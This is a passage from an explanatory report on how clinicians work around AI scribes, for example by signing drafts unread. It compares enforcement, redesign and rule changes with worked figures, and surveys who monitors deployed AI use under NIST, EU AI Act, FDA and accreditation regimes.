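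Users also notice the benefits of workarounds more readily than the costs. They expected nine of the 11 workarounds to make their own work flow better. They mentioned risks to patients most often and were less aware of effects on the hospital and its data. For example, the system let physicians order blood tests only after a visit had begun, so some clicked "start" before the patient arrived. If the patient never came, the system had already started billing for the tests, and administrators had to sort it out. Telling physicians about this might persuade some to stop, but they would still want the tests ready in time.

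The study covered one department, with 17 interviews and observation of six people, so there may be reasons besides these two. Still, an investigator can ask of any old workaround whether staff believe they are entitled to it and whether the official route has ever worked for them.

### Responses and how they go wrong

Beerepoot and van de Weerd (2018), in *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*, described 12 workarounds on one Dutch hospital ward to its team lead and discussed how to respond to each. Preventing a workaround takes a lot of management effort but leaves the official process unchanged, while redesigning the process takes as much effort and changes it. Adopting the workaround changes the process with less effort, because staff already work that way. Ignoring it requires neither effort nor a process change. The team lead mostly chose prevention, redesign or both, ignored two workarounds,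 and never chose adoption. The researchers couldn't check whether the ward carried out these decisions. An organisation with an AI assistant can also change only the rule, or withdraw the tool.

The main danger of enforcing the rule is sham compliance, in which the record shows a required step that nobody took. On the Dutch ward, a second nurse had to check certain drugs before a colleague gave them, but sometimes the second nurse supplied a personal code without looking. "It is about trusting each other," one nurse explained. In the hospital Boonstra and colleagues studied, a prompt reappeared four weeks after a physician had answered it and blocked prescribing until the physician entered new data, so the physician made something up. Clinicians in Blijleven and colleagues' study typed "x" in mandatory fields.

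Sham compliance can be worse than the original workaround. An invented answer looks like a fact, and the next clinician may act on it, whereas an empty field shows that something is missing. If a clinic made clinicians tick "I have read this note" before signing, those who now sign unread would probably tick the box unread. The clinic would then have false declarations in its records and less reason to investigate.

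Enforcement makes more sense when the step is quick, staff have time for it and software can check that they did it instead of relying on their word. It also helps to remove the reason for the workaround. On the Dutch ward, a trainee near the end of medical school logged in every morning as one of the physicians, because the trainee's own account allowed little more than viewing records. An account with the right permissions would have made the borrowed one unnecessary. Policing log-ins would have been laborious and would have stopped the trainee from working.

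**Redesign the tool or the work.** This is often the best response, but it fails if the designers have misunderstood the cause. It can also create opportunities for new workarounds. The software company in Blijleven and colleagues' study gave the neonatal unit a text field that appeared in patient lists. Other departments filled it with their own notes, which annoyed the neonatal staff. Shortening an AI scribe's drafts is also risky, since a shorter draft might leave out an allergy.

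**Changing the rule.** Some rules require more than anyone needs, but staff may not know the reason for a rule they dislike. Do-not-resuscitate orders at the Dutch university hospital were valid for up to a year, yet clinicians had to re-enter them at every readmission, weekly for some patients. Clinicians thought this wasted time, but the hospital required it because patients may change their minds without saying so. Dropping the rule would save time but lose the conversation with the patient, so a better change might be to ask the patient each time and let clinicians confirm the existing order with one click.

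Adding rules can lead to more workarounds, and Debono and colleagues point out that workarounds increase complexity when they accumulate around rules meant to reduce it. A clinic could instead narrow its rule for AI drafts, so that clinicians must check drugs, allergies and diagnoses against the visit but may skim the rest. This would work badly if many serious errors were in the parts they skim.

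*Working around health information systems* (Beerepoot, Ouali and colleagues, 2020) suggests that organisations prevent workarounds with harmful consequences and consider adopting those with good ones. That is sensible, but many workarounds have both kinds of consequence. Boonstra and colleagues' interviewees expected seven of the 11 workarounds to bring benefits and risks to the same group, usually the users themselves. A workaround that is safe for the expert who invented it may also be unsafe for colleagues who copy it. An adopted practice therefore needs written steps, limits and someone responsible for it. Otherwise the organisation may only be approving the drift towards higher risk that Leveson describes.

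**Withdrawing the tool** is right if the assistant does serious harm and no workable check can catch it. But people still have to do the work, and they may return to older workarounds or open an unapproved chatbot. Limits on copying in medical records had similar problems, and part of the early improvement later disappeared.

Leaving a harmless workaround alone is also reasonable, since no organisation has time to fix everything. Someone should write down the decision and a date to review it.

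### A worked decision

Suppose the clinic where 30% of notes go unread produces 1,000 AI-drafted notes a week, and a serious error survives in 4% of unread notes and 1% of read ones. Reading a note takes two minutes. The clinic could require everyone to read every note, or it could have the vendor shorten the notes so that each takes one minute to read, in the hope of cutting the unread share to 10%.

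| | Unread notes | Errors in unread notes | Errors in read notes | Total errors | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 300 | 12 | 7 | 19 | 23 hours |
| Enforce reading | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 33 hours |
| Shorten the notes | 100 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 hours |

Enforcement results in the fewest errors. Compared with changing nothing, it prevents nine errors for ten hours of extra reading, or just over an hour each, which is little time to spend preventing a serious error. Compared with shortening the notes, it prevents three more errors but takes about 18 more hours, or six hours each. In six hours, a clinician who sees twenty patients in an eight-hour day could see about 15 patients.

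Shortening the notes is probably the better first step. The three extra errors matter, but the estimate for enforcement assumes that clinicians who now skip notes, perhaps for lack of time, will find ten more hours a week to read them properly. If they click through 100 of the 300 currently skipped notes without reading them, enforcement leaves 13 errors, as shortening does, and takes 30 hours instead of 15.

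The case for shorter notes has weak points too:

- **The unread share might not fall.** If clinicians still skipped 30%, the clinic would save nearly 12 hours a week but still have 19 errors. The choice would then go back to enforcement, provided that the reading was real.
- **Shorter drafts might contain more errors.** If error rates rose by about 46% in both read and unread notes, the total would be back to 19. Leaving out allergies or negative findings could do this, so the clinic should test the short format on old recordings first.
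- **Reading might catch less than the figures imply.** The calculation assumes that an unread note would have a 1% error rate if someone read it. But the physicians in the test with planted errors missed two-thirds of them. If reluctant readers did the same, enforcement would leave 15 errors and shorter notes about 16. The difference between the two would then be too small to justify 18 hours.
- **The errors might not be equally serious.** If the three extra errors were mostly wrong doses of dangerous drugs, six hours each would be a small price.

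The clinic could also shorten the notes first and then enforce the reading rule. If everyone then read the notes, there would be 10 errors and 17 hours of reading, which is less time than with enforcement alone and no more errors. Shortening the notes first helps because a rule that takes one minute to follow is less likely to produce sham compliance than one that takes two. This order also fits Tucker and colleagues' result, since skipping a step is harder to excuse once the official system works.

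The example lacks the figures needed to justify withdrawing the scribe. If clinicians took five minutes to write each note themselves, they would spend a total of 83 hours a week on this, and their notes would contain errors too.

### Checking that the change worked

Beerepoot and van de Weerd recommend setting a monitoring period when deciding how to respond, then evaluating the workaround again and changing the response if necessary. Surviving errors are the clinic's obvious measure, but they are too rare for a small audit to detect a change reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.9% of notes to 1.3%, the clinic would have to check about 6,900 notes before the change and as many afterwards, nearly seven weeks' output each time.

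A fall in the share of notes left unread from 30% to 10% is much easier to detect. About 60 randomly chosen notes before and 60 after would be enough, if the clinic again asks about each one the same day. It should also repeat its seeded-error test with the new format.

Sham compliance often leaves a pattern. If the software requires a draft to stay open for 30 seconds, a cluster of drafts closed at 31 seconds would suggest that people are waiting for the button to appear. A sudden rise in recorded reading would also be a warning if clinicians corrected no more drug names than before and pharmacists found just as many discrepancies.

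A change may lead to new workarounds in other people's work. On the Dutch ward, physicians sometimes failed to enter a patient's medication after an operation, so a nurse had to phone them, interrupting their work, and then enter the details. An investigator who looked only at the physicians' screens would have missed these steps. After shortening the notes, the clinic should therefore ask pharmacists and family doctors whether they are phoning more often for missing details. It should also check whether clinicians are pasting in paragraphs from old notes, keeping private files or no longer using the scribe.

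If possible, the clinic should start with half its teams and compare them with the rest for a month or two, since the share of unread notes may change anyway with staffing or the season. It should check again after about six months. Boonstra and colleagues warn that some users keep their old workarounds after the system has improved, and they may need only a demonstration of the new format. If most of the clinic has gone back to skipping notes, the investigator has probably misjudged the cause and should look at the schedule before asking for even shorter drafts.

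## Who monitors use and what each party can see

Who should monitor an assistant's use depends partly on what each party can observe. Checking again after six months takes time, authority and data, and one party rarely has all three. The clinic that shortened its AI scribe's notes controls the schedule and can question its staff, but the vendor holds the record of who opened which draft. The language model's developer may also have replaced the model in the meantime.

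### What each party can observe

| Party | Can observe | Can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What users send to its model and what the model returns; trends across many customers | The user's job and employer's rules; whether anyone read the answer or acted on it |
| Product vendor | Recordings, drafts, edits and signing times inside its product, for every customer | Text that staff paste elsewhere; orders in other systems; the reason for an edit |
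| Deploying organisation | Its own records, rules and schedules; its staff at work | Changes to the model that nobody announces; personal accounts; other customers' experience |
| Regulator | Documents that manufacturers submit; reports of incidents | Ordinary use; harm that nobody connected with the assistant; products outside its remit |
| Affected person | What happened in the room; their own treatment and its results | The draft and its edits; whether anyone checked it; often, that an assistant was involved |

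Contracts can change these positions. A model developer may promise not to keep business customers' text, which leaves it with little more than counts.

The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus" when the decision had been to stop the drug. If the doctor signed the draft after ten seconds and a nurse copied the plan into a letter, the patient could take the drug for another month and fall ill. The model developer's servers would have processed a transcript and returned a fluent note. The vendor would have the ten-second reading time among thousands of others. The hospital would have the signed note and perhaps a stop order that contradicts it, and the family doctor would have the letter. The patient would know about the symptoms but might never have learnt that software wrote the instruction. If the regulator received a report at all, it would probably describe a drug reaction.

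The draft, the letter and the prescription pass through several organisations' systems and may have no identifier in common. Privacy law and contracts also limit what the organisations can send each other. Even if they pooled every log, someone would still have to ask whether the doctor had read the line about tacrolimus.

### What NIST found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the broadest survey of these problems in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The first workshop had 33 federal staff, the second 26 outside experts, and the third 157 people, including model hosts, deployers, evaluators and academics. The researchers sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

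- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operational:** whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system interact, including whether the system is transparent to them and its output is good.
- **Security:** where the system is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and policies.
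- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects are good for people.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature and produced the widest range of problems. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the topic. Participants wanted to know how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system, who the users are, and what usage data shows about their habits. They also doubted that pop-up surveys would help, because most people ignore them and those who do reply are the unhappy ones.

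The researchers cite an earlier study of model developers, which found that a developer doesn't know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors this and passes the information on. Privacy commitments to business customers may prevent that, and some parties have reason to withhold information that reflects badly on them. Workshop participants also raised the problem of staff using personal accounts.

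Rao and colleagues left open who should do the monitoring, because the participants had not agreed. Participants also asked who could act on a finding and how to avoid leaving the checking to end users. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before much of the evidence on AI scribes and coding agents appeared.

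The report covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out broader matters such as rates of adoption. That scope includes reading a draft, but probably not pasting a paragraph into a referral form or running a script on the data before Copilot receives it. An organisation could monitor all six categories and still know little about what staff do before they open the assistant or after they close it.

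### What the parties would have to share

For the tacrolimus case to come to light, information would have to move in several directions:

- The model developer would tell the vendor when the model changes, and the vendor would tell its customers.
- The vendor would give the hospital each original draft, the edits, the product version, and the times at which staff opened and signed it on any device.
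- The hospital would tell the vendor which errors staff had confirmed, and which steps they skip and why, without naming anyone.
- The hospital would tell patients that an assistant drafts the notes, and whom to contact if a letter looks wrong.
- Reports of serious harm to a regulator would include the version and what staff did with the output.

Sharing confirmed errors would help hospitals as well as the vendor. If an update doubled the share of notes with a wrong dose from 1% to 2%, a hospital that checks 300 notes a month would expect to find six errors instead of three. But even at the old rate, it would find six or more in about one month in twelve. Across 20 such hospitals, the expected total would rise from 60 to 120, an increase that would almost never happen by chance, so a vendor that pooled the reports could find the fault in a month.

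Removing names doesn't fully protect people. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity could let an outsider identify users. In a clinic with three doctors, anyone with the rota could work out which doctor was responsible for Tuesday afternoon's count of unread notes. The hospital could send monthly totals instead, but that would make it harder for the vendor to link a rise in unread notes to a particular update.

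### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets explicit monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices.

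Article 26 of the Act requires deployers, roughly the deploying organisations, to take steps to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which arguably includes enough time to do it. They must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

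If deployers have reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. This wording doesn't clearly cover a risk that arises only because staff depart from the instructions.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 9 requires a provider's risk assessment to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse and any risks that emerge from the monitoring data. If a hospital told the provider that staff skip the review step, the provider would have to consider that in its risk assessment.

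Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health that a system causes directly or indirectly. They generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, or 10 if someone has died. Medical device incidents mostly go through a separate reporting system.

An AI scribe that only drafts notes is probably not high-risk, so these duties may never apply to the clinic's unread drafts. They would apply to the hypothetical company where someone breaks Microsoft's rules by using Copilot to screen CVs. But a company that doesn't know about the screening won't monitor it, so it would first have to find the workaround some other way.

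### The US medical device regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reporting rules for medical devices already cover some workarounds. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, including through user error. Physicians' offices are exempt, and the rules apply only to products that count as devices.

The FDA has not added a duty to monitor how people use AI devices, but it has twice asked for advice. Its *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) lists user behaviour and workflow among the factors that can affect a system in practice. It includes a question on how clinicians' patterns of use influence performance over time, which is close to a question about workarounds.

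The second request, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, appeared in August 2026. Its ideas for monitoring include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

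Another question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it, and that the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is not guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and according to RAPS's *GenAI*, more than 500 people and organisations gave the FDA a wide variety of advice. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. But Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that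 formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't specify which generative AI tools count as devices, so some may stay outside its oversight.

The FDA has also hired ECRI, the patient safety organisation, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. In November, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part but had given no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

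Schabacker's remarks are more relevant to workarounds than the FDA's monitoring ideas are. Schabacker argued that a hospital can't learn how often reviewers catch serious errors just by requiring a clinician to look at AI-assisted X-ray readings, and that it has to decide what the reviewer should check and then audit whether the check works. These are recommendations to buyers, and the contract may not produce a framework that includes them.

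### Hospital accreditation

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on AI in September 2025. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe it as non-binding. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment.

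A voluntary certification based on the guidance followed in June 2026, according to *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Hospitals have to show that they have governance, safeguards and monitoring processes in place. The programme doesn't certify individual products or uses (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026), so a hospital with a well-run AI committee could earn the certificate even if one of its clinics leaves a third of its drafts unread. Hackensack Meridian Health became the first health system to earn it, Hughes reported in August in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026).

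The American College of Radiology has launched an accreditation programme that will evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026).

These duties and standards differ in how likely they are to bring a workaround to light:

| Duty or standard | Reach |
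|---|---|
| EU deployers' duties | Workarounds, if the instructions include the step that staff skip |
| EU providers' monitoring | Mostly system performance; workarounds if deployers report them |
| EU serious-incident reports | Workarounds only after serious harm that someone connects with the system |
| US device incident reports | The same, with user error expressly included |
| FDA's 2026 monitoring ideas | System performance; no duty yet |
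| US hospital certification | Whatever the hospital's own monitoring covers |

In December 2026, a hospital that wants to know whether clinicians read their drafts will mostly have to find out on its own initiative. This will probably remain true after 2028 for products that don't count as devices or high-risk systems.

### Developers or deploying organisations

The main argument for making developers monitor use is scale. They can pool data from many customers, as in the example of wrong doses, and one change to the product can remove an obstacle everywhere. They can also spread the work of auditing across those customers. Checking 300 notes at five minutes each takes 25 hours, which is two and a half hours per clinician in a practice of ten but a minute and a half per clinician in a hospital with 1,000.

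The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association urged the FDA to concentrate monitoring on higher-risk AI devices and to deal with shortages of infrastructure and resources. The association has an interest in lighter requirements because its members would bear much of the cost, but participants in the NIST workshops also described monitoring as expensive and qualified staff as hard to find.

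A developer usually can't tell a workaround from intended use, because it doesn't know each employer's rules. To find out, it would need more patient data and more information about how individual clinicians work. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because evidence that nobody reads the assistant's drafts could discourage buyers.

Deploying organisations know their own rules, can compare the assistant's output with their other records, and can change work schedules as well as the assistant's settings. They also have a conflict of interest, because they set the schedule that causes the workaround. Their monitoring reduces staff privacy.

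Commercial secrecy limits what organisations can find out about the AI products they deploy. Hall Render (2026) explains that even a device manufacturer may have little access to information about the model inside its product, although the model affects which requests the product refuses and how it formats answers. The FDA has asked whether model developers could submit this information to it confidentially, for manufacturers to cite in their applications. This would help the regulator, but hospitals still would not see the information.

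A hospital could still learn a lot without seeing any secrets. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect model updates through contracts and technical controls. A hospital could use both by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to give notice of every update, and by running the same ten test recordings through the scribe each month and comparing the drafts.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, proposes that developers test for common kinds of misuse before release and track the system's stability and any drift in its performance. Organisations that adopt a professional tool would evaluate whether it is safe in their workflow. Google sells AI models and so benefits from leaving much of the costly fieldwork to customers, but the division does match what each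 party can see.

Splitting monitoring between the developer and the hospital works less well when a change in the product alters what people do. If an update makes drafts twice as long and clinicians stop reading them, the developer may see stable accuracy while the hospital sees what looks like a staff problem. Someone has to compare the date of the update with when unread notes began to rise, and the hospital is better placed to do this if the vendor has told it about the update.

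It seems best to make the deploying organisation responsible for monitoring use, and to require the vendor to supply the data and announce changes. A hospital can write this into its contract without waiting for regulators. Small practices have less bargaining power and less time, so their vendors or a shared body, such as ECRI's reporting network for AI incidents, would have to do more. According to ECRI, the network investigates reports from clinicians and hospitals and shares the findings with whoever submitted them. But the network depends on people noticing a problem.

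Whoever monitors a tool needs the power to act on what they find. Schabacker advises hospitals to settle who has that power before they introduce a tool, and Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding the tool in a single case, suspending it across a unit, and allowing it back into use. Any clinician can override an AI scribe by rejecting a draft. The hospital should name someone to decide when to suspend the scribe and when to bring it back, preferably not the manager whose productivity figures depend on keeping it running.
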